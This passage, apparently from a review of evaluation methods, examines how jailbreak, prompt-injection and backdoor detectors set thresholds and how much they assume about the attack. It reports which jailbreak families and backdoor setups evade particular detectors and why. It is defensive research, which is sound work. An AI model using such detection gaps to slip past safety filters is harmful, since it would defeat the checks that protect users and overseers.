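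However, the reuse is partly an assumption of the data set. Piet and colleagues generated 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing repeatedly from 76 templates on a website called JailbreakChat. They drew a template more often if it had many votes or was gaining them quickly, so votes stand in for actual use. They also treated the day a template's votes peaked as its first appearance and left out the earlier days. The data therefore can't show how a detector would have handled a template while only a few people knew about it.

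The retrained detector did much worse when the attack really was new. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts from two optimisation attacks that are not in the data set, AutoDAN and GCG. It flagged 10% and 14%, respectively, of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A second system, which tries a suspicious prompt's wording on ten other harmful requests and checks the answers, flagged 51% and 79%. It needs no examples of the attack, but it only examines prompts that have already produced a harmful answer.

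A TPR measured on popular prompts is a fair estimate of the share of copied prompts that a service would catch, but a poor estimate of the share it would catch from the few attackers who write their own. Those attackers may be the ones the service most needs to stop.

### Updating after the first sighting

A defender who can't foresee an attack may still be able to learn from it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appears, rather than building a detector that stops them all in advance. Its benchmark contains six jailbreak strategies, and the defender receives a few successful examples of each. A language model writes imitations of these examples aimed at other harmful requests, and the defender uses the imitations to adapt the detector. The best of the five methods tested was to fine-tune Llama Guard 2, a language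 model that classifies prompts. The researchers then reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same as before.

After seeing one example of each strategy, this method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 99.6% on new prompts of the same kind and by 93.6% on variants the defender had not seen. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Across both kinds of prompt, ASR was 12% without imitations and about 1.3% with the full 1,000 attempts per strategy.

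The unseen variants closely resembled the known attacks. In one strategy, the attacker encodes the harmful request. The defender saw examples in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the test used Morse code. The benchmark also starts after an attack has first succeeded. Peng and colleagues assumed that the defender can recognise a jailbroken answer once the user has received it, and they did not count the answers users would receive before the update.

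*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what can happen in that period. The detector LlamaGuard-8B flagged 72% of 100 harmful requests written in plain English. When the researchers disguised the same requests using three jailbreak methods, it flagged 50%, 20% and 12%.

AdaptiveGuard is designed to detect new attacks automatically. It uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unfamiliar a prompt is, as Lee and colleagues did for images, and updates the detector when the distance passes a threshold. In its developers' tests, it flagged 95.5% of unseen jailbreak prompts as unfamiliar. It then took between 2 and 38 update steps, with a median of 2, to reach its best detection rate on a new attack.

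Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, got much worse results from AdaptiveGuard when they compared it with their own system. On four new threats, AdaptiveGuard marked only 20–60% of the prompts as unfamiliar. On two others, it never triggered an update because the prompts were harmful but looked like ordinary traffic. These figures come from a competitor, but they point to a real limitation of measuring unfamiliarity, which can't detect attacks that look familiar.

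Ming and colleagues' system runs in a product of the security company Sangfor, where two of them work. When staff confirm a new threat, they supply at least 30 examples. The system generates about 4,000 training prompts from these and retrains the detector. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. Ming and colleagues published test results for every version, so readers can compare each detector with the one it replaced.

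| New threat | F1 before the update | F1 after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territorial sovereignty | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The first column probably exaggerates how badly a detector does on new threats in general, since staff picked threats that the detector was missing. The second may be slightly too high, because Ming and colleagues appear to have applied their release rule to the same scores they report as results. Under that rule, a version had to reach an F1 of 95 before release, and those that fell short got more training.

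A detector can score low before an update because of false alarms rather than missed attacks. On role-play prompts, the original detector had a TPR of 97.4% but an FPR of 66.9%, because it flagged almost anything written as role-play. The update cut the FPR to 1.7% and left the TPR about the same. An unfamiliar attack can therefore also lead to weeks of false alarms for harmless users.

The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time it takes to notice the threat or collect 30 examples. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, and staff had to handle the other, an attack in a language with little training data. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step, which takes about two hours per update, because it makes it harder for an attacker to corrupt the detector with misleading examples.

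The defence in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) starts with an empty memory. Whenever it judges that a jailbreak has worked, it writes a rule describing the method, and later prompts that use the same method trigger the rule. Hu and Hooi include prompts that succeed before a rule exists in the attack success rate. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, this rate was close to zero after the first batch of 20 prompts for all four attack families. The researchers fed in one family at a time, which makes each family easier to learn than it would be in mixed traffic.

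Some of their totals are hard to reconcile with an empty memory at the start. For three of the four families, the overall ASR on Gemini was 0.1%. AdvBench, the source of the harmful requests, contains 520, so 0.1% is less than one success. Yet one of these attacks, DeepInception, succeeded 25.7% of the time on the undefended model, which would mean about five successes in the first batch of 20. The reported figures may therefore understate how many attacks succeed before the defence has its first rule.

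Updates can also come from published research. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that collects jailbreak prompts from public data sets and summarises new papers on attacks, for example weekly or monthly. This lets the defender learn about a public attack before being hit by it, but doesn't help against attacks that nobody has published.

### When the assumption is sound

It is reasonable to assume a known attack if the attack will stay the same. The clearest case is a search through old records, such as when a company learns of a new jailbreak and checks its logs to find out who used it last month. The logged prompts can no longer change. The assumption is almost as reasonable for copied prompts, as long as the people using them don't edit them when they stop working. It is less reasonable when attackers adapt. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences,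 most of them with an attack success rate above 90%.

If the attack is new but the defender can update, the time before the update has to be short. A rough estimate of the cost is:

attacks missed = attempts per day × days until the new detector is running × (1 − TPR of the old detector)

Suppose there are 100 attempts a day and the old detector catches 43% of them, the TPR of Sangfor's original detector on gambling requests. Then 38 attempts get through during a 16-hour update, and about 214 during a 90-hour one. If nobody notices the attack for a week, another 399 get through before the update begins. In this example, noticing the attack sooner would help more than retraining faster.

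The defender also has to be able to tolerate those first successes. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may not be enough where a single harmful answer could do serious damage. It is better suited to cases where an attacker needs many exchanges with the model to cause harm, or where people tend to try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous. Where even one success is unacceptable, the relevant TPR is the detector's TPR before anyone had seen the attack.

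## Setting the threshold from clean data or from known attacks

A defender who has never seen an attack can still set a threshold, because the FPR depends only on how harmless inputs score. The TPR then depends on where the attack's scores fall. A defender with attack examples can look at the scores of both harmless and attack inputs before choosing a threshold. Four procedures are common, and two of them need no attack examples.

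### Thresholds from harmless inputs

In the first procedure, the maker decides on an acceptable FPR, α, and scores a set C of harmless calibration inputs. The threshold is the score that only a share α of them exceed. In the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x; R) : x in C }

For an FPR of 5%, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the harmless scores. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses a similar rule for a jailbreak detector called RTV, setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on harmless and openly harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks included. But a developer looking for poisoned training data may not have a set of examples known to be clean.

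With few calibration inputs, the exact rank matters. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which presents a detector for adversarial images, sorts n harmless scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position k:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 200 prompts and a target of 5%, k is 191, so nine of the 200 score above the threshold. With a target of 1%, k is 199 and the threshold is the second-highest score. A maker with fewer than 99 prompts can't aim for 1%, because k would be larger than n. The rule then sets the threshold at infinity and the detector flags nothing.

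This rule keeps the FPR at or below α on average, provided that the calibration inputs and future harmless inputs behave like random draws from one source. With a single calibration set of 200 prompts, the true FPR typically misses a 5% target by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction, and a 1% target by 0.7 points. The maker also needs separate harmless data for fitting the detector and for setting the threshold, since a detector tends to score the data it was fitted to as more normal than fresh data. *PASA* (2024), which also covers adversarial images, sets thresholds for FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10% and then reports the FPRs measured on test images, because the measured rates are unlikely to match the targets.

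The second procedure replaces the quantile with a formula:

τ = mean of the harmless scores + c × their standard deviation

If the scores follow a normal distribution, c = 2.33 gives an FPR of 1% and c = 3 gives 0.13%. The formula needs fewer examples than estimating a high quantile, but the calculated FPR is wrong if the scores have a longer tail. With exponentially distributed scores, c = 3 gives an FPR of 1.8%, about 14 times the rate for normally distributed scores.

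### Thresholds from attack examples

In the third procedure, developers try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the best accuracy or F1. *JailGuard* (2023) describes a detector that compares a model's responses to altered copies of an input. Its developers tried thresholds from 0.001 to 1 on a development set containing 70% of their data, including attacks, and chose 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

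The best threshold can be arbitrary. Shire and Kim (*PIDS-Bench*, 2026) trained the same prompt-injection classifier five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold with the highest F1 on labelled validation prompts. The five thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. The five versions performed about equally well, because F1 hardly changed between those values.

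None of those thresholds prevented false alarms on unusual harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier had an FPR of 1.2% on ordinary test prompts and 31.4% on harmless prompts about security and related topics. Shire and Kim collected the second group as a stress test, so 31.4% is not an estimate for everyday traffic. They also tried every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, and the lowest FPR on the stress-test prompts averaged 22.6%.

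Tuning for F1 can also increase false alarms. It lowered the threshold of a detector released by ProtectAI from the default of 0.5 to 0.002. The TPR rose from 85.8% to 91.3%, but the FPR on Shire and Kim's full set of difficult harmless prompts rose from 21.6% to 32.2%.

In the fourth procedure, researchers set the threshold so that the detector catches a chosen share of the attack examples, usually 95%, and report the resulting FPR. They normally use the test examples themselves to set it.

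### A worked example

Suppose harmless inputs have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for attacks A and B have the same spread, with means of 3 and 1.5. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ is an attack's mean score, then:

FPR = 1 − Φ(τ)

TPR = 1 − Φ(τ − μ)

AUROC = Φ(μ / √2)

The AUROC is 98.3% for A and 85.6% for B, whatever the threshold.

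| How the maker sets the threshold | Threshold | FPR | TPR on A | TPR on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of harmless scores above it | 2.33 | 1.0% | 75.0% | 20.4% |
| 5% of harmless scores above it | 1.64 | 5.0% | 91.2% | 44.2% |
| Best accuracy on A | 1.50 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 50.0% |
| Catches 95% of A | 1.36 | 8.8% | 95.0% | 55.8% |
| Best accuracy on B | 0.75 | 22.7% | 98.8% | 77.3% |
| Catches 95% of B | −0.14 | 55.8% | 99.9% | 95.0% |

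A maker who tunes the threshold on A misses half of B. If the maker retunes it for B, the results table will show true-positive rates of 93.3% on A and 77.3% on B, but the rate on B comes with a false-positive rate of 22.7%. A threshold set from clean data lets the maker report the true-positive rate on B as a held-out result, though it doesn't catch more of B.

The accuracy thresholds assume equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs. If only 1% of inputs were attacks, the most accurate threshold for A would be 3.03, with an FPR of 0.12% and a TPR of 49%. A maker who tunes for accuracy on a balanced set therefore also assumes that half of all inputs will be attacks.

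Real detectors can show a much wider spread than A and B. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three released prompt-injection detectors at the 99th percentile of their scores on one collection of harmless prompts, then used the same thresholds to test them on direct injections, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of 1% or less, so slightly lower thresholds would have caught few of them.

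### FPR at 95% TPR

Researchers often use FPR at 95% TPR to compare detectors. In the worked example, it is 8.8% for attack A and 55.8% for attack B, but the two figures use different thresholds. To catch at least 95% of each attack, the detector must use the lower threshold, which flags 55.8% of harmless inputs, not the 32.3% average of the two figures. A table of FPRs at 95% TPR may not show that the threshold changes between columns.

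In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object to choosing a new threshold for each test set, because a deployed detector has only one. Using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they compared three ways of setting the threshold for ODIN, which detects unfamiliar images.

| How they set the threshold | FPR | TPR on TinyImageNet | TPR on house numbers |
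|---|---|---|---|
| On each test set, so that the FPR equals the share missed | 4.7% and 18.5% | 95.3% | 81.5% |
| On familiar images, for an FPR of 5% | 5.0% | 95.7% | 49.1% |
| On a separate set of unfamiliar images, CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 99.5% | 83.0% |

For house numbers, the clean-data threshold gives a far lower TPR than the threshold set on the test images. Most of the difference comes from allowing fewer false alarms, but a reader who saw only the 81.5% TPR might not realise that it required an FPR of 18.5%. The loss isn't inevitable, since a second detector, SNGP, caught 95% of the house numbers with its clean-data threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend using one threshold for all test sets, chosen from familiar images or from unfamiliar images that are not in the final test.

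They also found that papers use "FPR at 95% TPR" for two different measures. Some authors count the attacks or unfamiliar images as positives, so the threshold depends on them, while others count the familiar images as positives. *In or Out?* (2023), for instance, sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, as Liang and colleagues did with ODIN. This needs only clean data and wrongly flags 5% of familiar images. The "FPR" in these papers is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses.

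In the worked example, both versions happen to give 8.8% for A and 55.8% for B because all three groups have the same spread. If B's standard deviation were 2, a threshold that caught 95% of B would flag 96.3% of harmless inputs, while one that accepted 95% of harmless inputs would miss 52.9% of B.

*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) defines "detection error" as the lowest error over all possible thresholds, with equal weight on both groups. That error equals one minus the best accuracy on a balanced test set, so it would be 6.7% for A and 22.7% for B. A defender can achieve it only by knowing the test scores in advance.

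### Harmless prompts from real users

Setting the threshold from clean data removes the assumption that the defender has the attack at that point. The defender still has to know what harmless traffic will look like. If the detector compares inputs with stored examples, those examples also have to include suitable attacks.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested both assumptions on four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), using twelve families of published jailbreaks. They left out adaptive attackers.

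They tested four detectors that read signals from inside the language model:

- MTK compares a prompt with its bank of stored prompts at every layer.
- GradSafe, as *GradSafe* (2024) describes it, pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure". It calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely, and compares the result with a stored pattern from unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its state when refusing.
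- The linear probe is a simple classifier that the researchers trained on MTK's bank.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced MTK, a detector built without using any jailbreaks. They reported that it detected 95% of GCG attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Their threshold is a quantile of the detector's scores on benign prompts, but they describe the calibration data in three ways. Their formula uses the benign prompts that the detector was fitted to, some of their experiments use 200 prompts from Dolly (a collection of instructions written for training chatbots), and their main comparison uses 20% of a validation set.

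Tehabsim and colleagues could not fully reconstruct the last version from the released code, so they tried two kinds of calibration data. The first was 200 Dolly prompts. Calibrated on these with a target FPR of 5%, MTK caught 92.9% of GCG prompts on Llama-2 and flagged about 5% of other Dolly prompts, close to the published result. But on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, the same thresholds gave FPRs from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four models.

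Chance can't explain most of this. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that a threshold set from 200 prompts should rarely give an FPR above about 9% if the calibration and test prompts come from the same source. The small calibration set wasn't the cause either, because the same number of ToxicChat prompts gave a lower FPR on ToxicChat. One likely reason is that MTK's reference bank also contains 300 Dolly prompts, so it scores other Dolly prompts as especially normal, which lowers the threshold.

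The other detectors had the same problem to varying degrees. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, thresholds set on Dolly exceeded the target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, counting a simple baseline that reads only the text.

The second kind of calibration data, a separate part of ToxicChat, brought the FPR close to 5%, but the detectors caught fewer attacks. The table gives the linear probe's average TPR over the twelve families.

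| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | TPR, Dolly threshold | TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A researcher who set the threshold on Dolly and measured false alarms there too would report the higher TPRs alongside an FPR of about 5%. Both figures would be correct, but real users would get two to four times as many false alarms as reported.

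### Detection of each attack family

The averages also hide large differences between attack families. These are MTK's TPRs with thresholds set on ToxicChat for an FPR of 5%.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (suffix attack) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu (translated requests) | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
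| nanoGCG | 42.9% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| IJP (jailbreaks found online) | 96.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 72.5% |
| JailJudge | 54.8% | 87.6% | 55.0% | 51.2% |
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| TAP | 80.0% | 92.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| PAP, written by GPT-3.5 | 73.7% | 68.4% | 36.8% | 52.6% |
| PAP, written by GPT-4 | 68.2% | 72.7% | 59.1% | 47.7% |
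| PAP, written by Llama-2 | 24.3% | 40.5% | 32.4% | 27.0% |
| **Average** | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

MTK's AUROC was at least 0.845 in all 48 cases. The hardest attack families to detect vary by model. For example, AutoDAN is among the easiest families to detect on Llama-2 and the hardest on Mistral. Some results are based on few prompts, including those for the three PAP families, which have 19, 44 and 37 prompts.

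The released SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues checked whether the low TPRs were specific to that request. They combined the published attack text with 850 different requests and got similar results. When they removed the suffixes, MTK's TPR rose from 11.2% to 93.5% on Llama-2 and from 0.7% to 96.9% on Llama-3.

The detectors catch far fewer attacks when the limit on false alarms is stricter. The next table gives average TPRs over the twelve families for target FPRs of 1% and 5%. These averages are not a fair ranking of the detectors, because the researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect and also had to adapt GradSafe on every model except Llama-2.

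| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% / 57.0% | 17.4% / 74.2% | 16.0% / 60.8% | 36.9% / 55.4% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% / 69.7% | 20.0% / 64.6% | 17.8% / 35.0% | 21.3% / 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% / 48.8% | 1.2% / 8.5% | 0.8% / 9.4% | 26.8% / 52.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% / 70.5% | 41.6% / 68.3% | 28.6% / 50.6% | 18.8% / 40.3% |

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are jailbreaks spread evenly over the twelve families. At the FPRs measured for MTK on Llama-3, the 5% setting would catch 74 jailbreaks and raise about 3,200 false alarms, while the 1% setting would catch 17 and raise about 600. Staff would have far fewer flagged prompts to check at the 1% setting, but the share of those that were real jailbreaks would rise only from 2.3% to 2.8%.

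At the 1% setting, the internal detectors missed almost every SAA prompt. Their TPR was zero in 13 of the 16 combinations and at most 9.8% in the other three. The text-only baseline, which flags passages to which a language model assigns low probability, caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models. It did poorly on jailbreaks written in fluent language, so it could complement the other detectors but not replace them.

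### Attacks in the reference data

MTK needs no jailbreaks, but its reference bank contains 800 harmful prompts. Some come from AdvBench, whose requests Zhang and colleagues also used to build their test jailbreaks. Of the bank's 800 benign prompts, 200 come from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The reported FPR of 2% on such requests was also measured on OR-Bench. The maker therefore knew the sources of the test data, even though the jailbreak methods were new.

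Tehabsim and colleagues tested how much the contents of the bank matter. They replaced 200 of its harmful prompts with prompts resembling SAA, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they instead replaced 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They refitted the detector and reset the threshold on harmless prompts each time. Each cell gives the TPR on SAA, followed by the average TPR on the other eleven families, both averaged over three banks.

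| Change to the bank | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary harmful prompts | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| 200 SAA-like prompts | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the change let MTK catch every instance of an attack it had almost always missed, with some loss on other families. On Mistral, it made detection much worse. The threshold came from harmless prompts in every case, so a maker could truthfully say that no attack examples were used to set it, but the TPR of 100% would still be a known-attack result.

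MTK's score shows how stored attacks can have this effect. At each layer, the detector sorts the bank by distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts:

average rank = 5.5 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₀) / 10

Here m₁ is the number of harmful prompts closer than the nearest benign one, m₂ the number closer than the second nearest, and so on. If the ten nearest prompts are all benign, the average rank is 5.5. If the three nearest are harmful and the next ten are benign, it is 8.5. MTK flags prompts whose ranks across the layers differ from the usual benign pattern. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer harmful prompts ahead of their benign neighbours than ordinary benign prompts did. Adding SAA-like prompts to the harmful half presumably gave SAA prompts harmful neighbours.

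Small accidents in the bank's contents can also affect the results. Tehabsim and colleagues found three badly formatted prompts in one of MTK's sources that often ranked close to SAA prompts on Llama-2. AUROC on SAA tended to be higher when a random draw put more of these prompts in the bank, with a rank correlation of 0.83 over 50 draws. The three prompts had little to do with the low TPR at the 5% setting.

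MTK's released code fixes a random seed for each model, which determines the bank, the sample of attack prompts and the fitted detector. Tehabsim and colleagues reran MTK with seeds 0 to 49. The released seed ranked first by average AUROC for Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, and second for Llama-2. A randomly chosen seed would rank first about once in 50 times, but the researchers draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose the seeds.

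On Mistral, the released seed gave a TPR of 100% on SAA, compared with a median of 30.3% over the 50 seeds. When the researchers redrew the bank but kept the test prompts and the rest of the detector fixed, the TPR still ranged from 0% to 100%. With every seed they tried, MTK caught less than 20% of the prompts in at least one family of 50 or more prompts.

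## Detecting poisoned training data without knowing how much is poisoned

A developer who trains a model on outside data may have no clean examples for setting a detector's threshold. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of researchers training a model to predict autism from home videos uploaded by parents. To get a clean set, the researchers would have to supervise the filming, which may be impossible and could change how the children behave.

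Without clean data, the developer has to rely on assumptions about things the attacker decides, such as how many training examples are poisoned, what the trigger looks like and which class the model is meant to output.

Veldanda and Garg assume that someone who downloads a finished model has a small set of clean images but never sees the poisoned ones. The developer who trains the model has the poisoned images but can't tell which they are.

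### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed a way to find poisoned images without a set of images known to be clean. In the attack they studied, the attacker takes images of one class, adds a small mark such as a coloured pixel, labels them as another class (the target class) and puts them in the training data. The network then learns to associate the mark with the target class. Tran and colleagues expected the network's internal features for these images to differ from those for ordinary images of the target class.

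Their method has seven steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For every image x with a given label, record the features R(x) that the network computes at one of its later layers.
3. Calculate the average features R̂ for that label and subtract them from each image's features.
4. Find the direction v along which the results vary most. This is the top singular vector of a matrix with one row per image.
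5. Give each image the score τ = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)².
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on the remaining images.

The poisoned images influence v because they add to the variance. If they make up a share ε of the images with a label, and Δ is the difference between the average features of the clean and poisoned groups, the variance along the line joining the two averages includes an extra term:

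extra variance = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

When this term is large, v points roughly from one group to the other, and the poisoned images get high scores. The term is 0.09‖Δ‖² if 10% of the images are poisoned and 0.0099‖Δ‖², about a ninth as much, if 1% are.

Tran and colleagues proved that the two groups can be separated along v if neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction and

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

For the guarantee to hold, the averages have to be at least 7.7σ apart with 10% poisoned, and at least 24.5σ apart with 1%. The method can work at smaller distances, and Tran and colleagues call the constants "somewhat arbitrary", but the guarantee does require a smaller share of poisoned images to differ more from the clean ones.

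The main results cover eight backdoors on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. With 500 poisoned images added to the target class, the method left between 0 and 7 in the data. With 250 added, it left between 0 and 57. Even with 57 left, the retrained network put only 2.0% of marked test images in the target class, compared with 74.2% before the removal and 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

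These tests used some knowledge of the attack. Tran and colleagues define ε as an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, but they also use it for the number they added, so they appear to have given the method the true number. They also reported results for the layer at which the method removed the most poisoned images on average, which a developer couldn't identify without knowing which images were poisoned. The choice of layer may not have mattered much, since the method worked at many of the later layers.

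### What happens when the assumed share is wrong

Suppose a class has p poisoned images and the method removes r images in total. Even if every poisoned image scores higher than every clean one, two limits apply:

clean images lost ≥ r − p

poisoned images left ≥ p − r

If 10% of a class of 5,000 images is assumed to be poisoned, that is 500 images, so the method removes 750.

| Poisoned images actually present | Clean images lost, at least | Poisoned images left, at least |
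|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 0 |
| 50 | 700 | 0 |
| 500 | 250 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 250 |

The 250 poisoned images in the last row could be enough to keep the backdoor working. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that a single-pixel backdoor succeeded 89% of the time with 250 poisoned images in the training data. The images left after a removal step might be less effective, since they have the weakest trace.

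The method discards many more clean images across the whole data set, because the developer doesn't know the target class and has to remove images from every class. For CIFAR-10, it would remove 7,500 images, of which at most 500 are poisoned if the assumption is right. It would therefore discard at least 7,000 of the 50,000 clean images, a false positive rate of at least 14%. It would remove 7,500 images even if none were poisoned, because the number removed doesn't depend on the scores.

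Assuming a smaller share reduces these losses but leaves the developer exposed to larger attacks. With an assumed share of 1%, the method removes 75 images from each class, so at least 425 of 500 poisoned images would remain. Small poisoned shares can also be harmful. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), a study of models that process computer code, every attack configuration reached an ASR of 100%, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

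### Finding smaller numbers of poisoned images

The original method can also fail because it ranks the images badly. In tests by Hayase and colleagues with between about 64 and 256 poisoned images, it removed clean images instead of the poisoned ones, and the retrained network was more vulnerable to the backdoor than a network with no defence. With 512 or more poisoned images, it removed the backdoor completely.

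Hayase and colleagues explain that clean images often vary most in some direction that has nothing to do with the backdoor. The method then scores images along that direction and misses the poison. Their own method, SPECTRE, tries to correct for the normal variation first:

1. It identifies the likely target class, so that it only has to remove images from that class.
2. It reduces the features to a smaller number of directions, k. Without this step, a class of 5,000 images would be far too small for a reliable estimate of how 4,096 features vary together.
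3. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean images with a procedure designed to tolerate a share ε of corrupted data.
4. It rescales the features so that the clean images vary about equally in every direction.
5. It scores the images and removes the highest-scoring 1.5εn, where n is the number of images in the class.

If the first step finds the right class, the minimum number of clean images lost in the CIFAR-10 example falls from 7,000 to 250. However, the assumed poisoned share now affects both the covariance estimate and the number of images removed. Hayase and colleagues report that performance isn't sensitive to the number removed, but the limits in the table above still apply.

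The score's α setting controls how much weight the directions with the most remaining variation receive. At α = 0, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre, divided by k. At α = ∞, it uses only the top direction, as the original method does. The next table gives the number of poisoned images left after removal. In the second and third attacks, the attacker divided the poisoned images into groups with different marks.

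| Attack | Poisoned images | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two marks | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three marks | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 in all their experiments. This is a fairer test than choosing a new value for each attack, but the evidence that 4 is a good value comes from known attacks. The number of images removed in each row also depends on the true share of poisoned images.

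### Knowing the target class or the trigger

A defence can fail even when the defender knows the target class and roughly how many images are poisoned. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on an attack whose poisoned images show no visible trigger. The researchers gave the defence the poisoned class, which they acknowledged a real defender wouldn't know. They set the threshold at the 85th percentile, which matches the 1.5 rule for an assumed poisoned share of 10%. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images the defence flagged was among the 100 poisoned ones. Flagging 15% of the images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned images.

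*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) gave SPECTRE similar help by having it search only the target class. In this attack, the backdoor is planted during dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small artificial one. SPECTRE worked on some data sets, including photographs of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image collection.

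Neural Cleanse was also given the target class in six of the nine tests in the 2020 review by Veldanda and Garg, who call such help "oracular knowledge". Two of those results are described earlier. The attack success rates in the other four tests, all on face-recognition networks, were as follows.

| Backdoor | Before the defence | After Neural Cleanse, with the target class known |
|---|---|---|
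| Sunglasses | 100% | 38.1% |
| Lipstick | 91.5% | 28.4% |
| Lipstick, coloured eyebrows or sunglasses, all leading to one class | 92.2%, 92.2%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 8.7% |
| The same three triggers, each leading to a different class | 91.5%, 91.4%, 100% | 30.8%, 0%, 95.7% |

Veldanda and Garg counted a defence as successful if it brought the attack's success rate below 20%, a threshold they considered generous. Neural Cleanse met it in only two of the six tests in which the defender knew the target class.

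Another defence in the review estimates a range of possible triggers and must be given the trigger's size and location. Veldanda and Garg couldn't apply it to five of the nine backdoors, because the triggers varied in position, came in separate pieces or differed from image to image. With extra help, the defence reduced the sunglasses backdoor's success rate to 1.9%, but the network's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 97.9% to 77.6%.

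A detector's score can also depend on assumptions about the attack. STRIP, which checks inputs to a trained model, blends each input with several clean images and flags it if the model's prediction hardly changes. This assumes that a trigger will override whatever else is in the picture. STRIP's threshold comes from clean images, not attack examples. At a false positive rate of 3%, it missed 10.3% of inputs with the sunglasses trigger. It missed 99.2% on a backdoor that sends each class of image to a different wrong class, because the prediction then depends on the rest of the picture as well as on the trigger.

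### Three ways to set TeCo's threshold

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced TeCo, another detector that looks for triggers in the inputs to a finished model. TeCo needs only the model's predicted class for each image.

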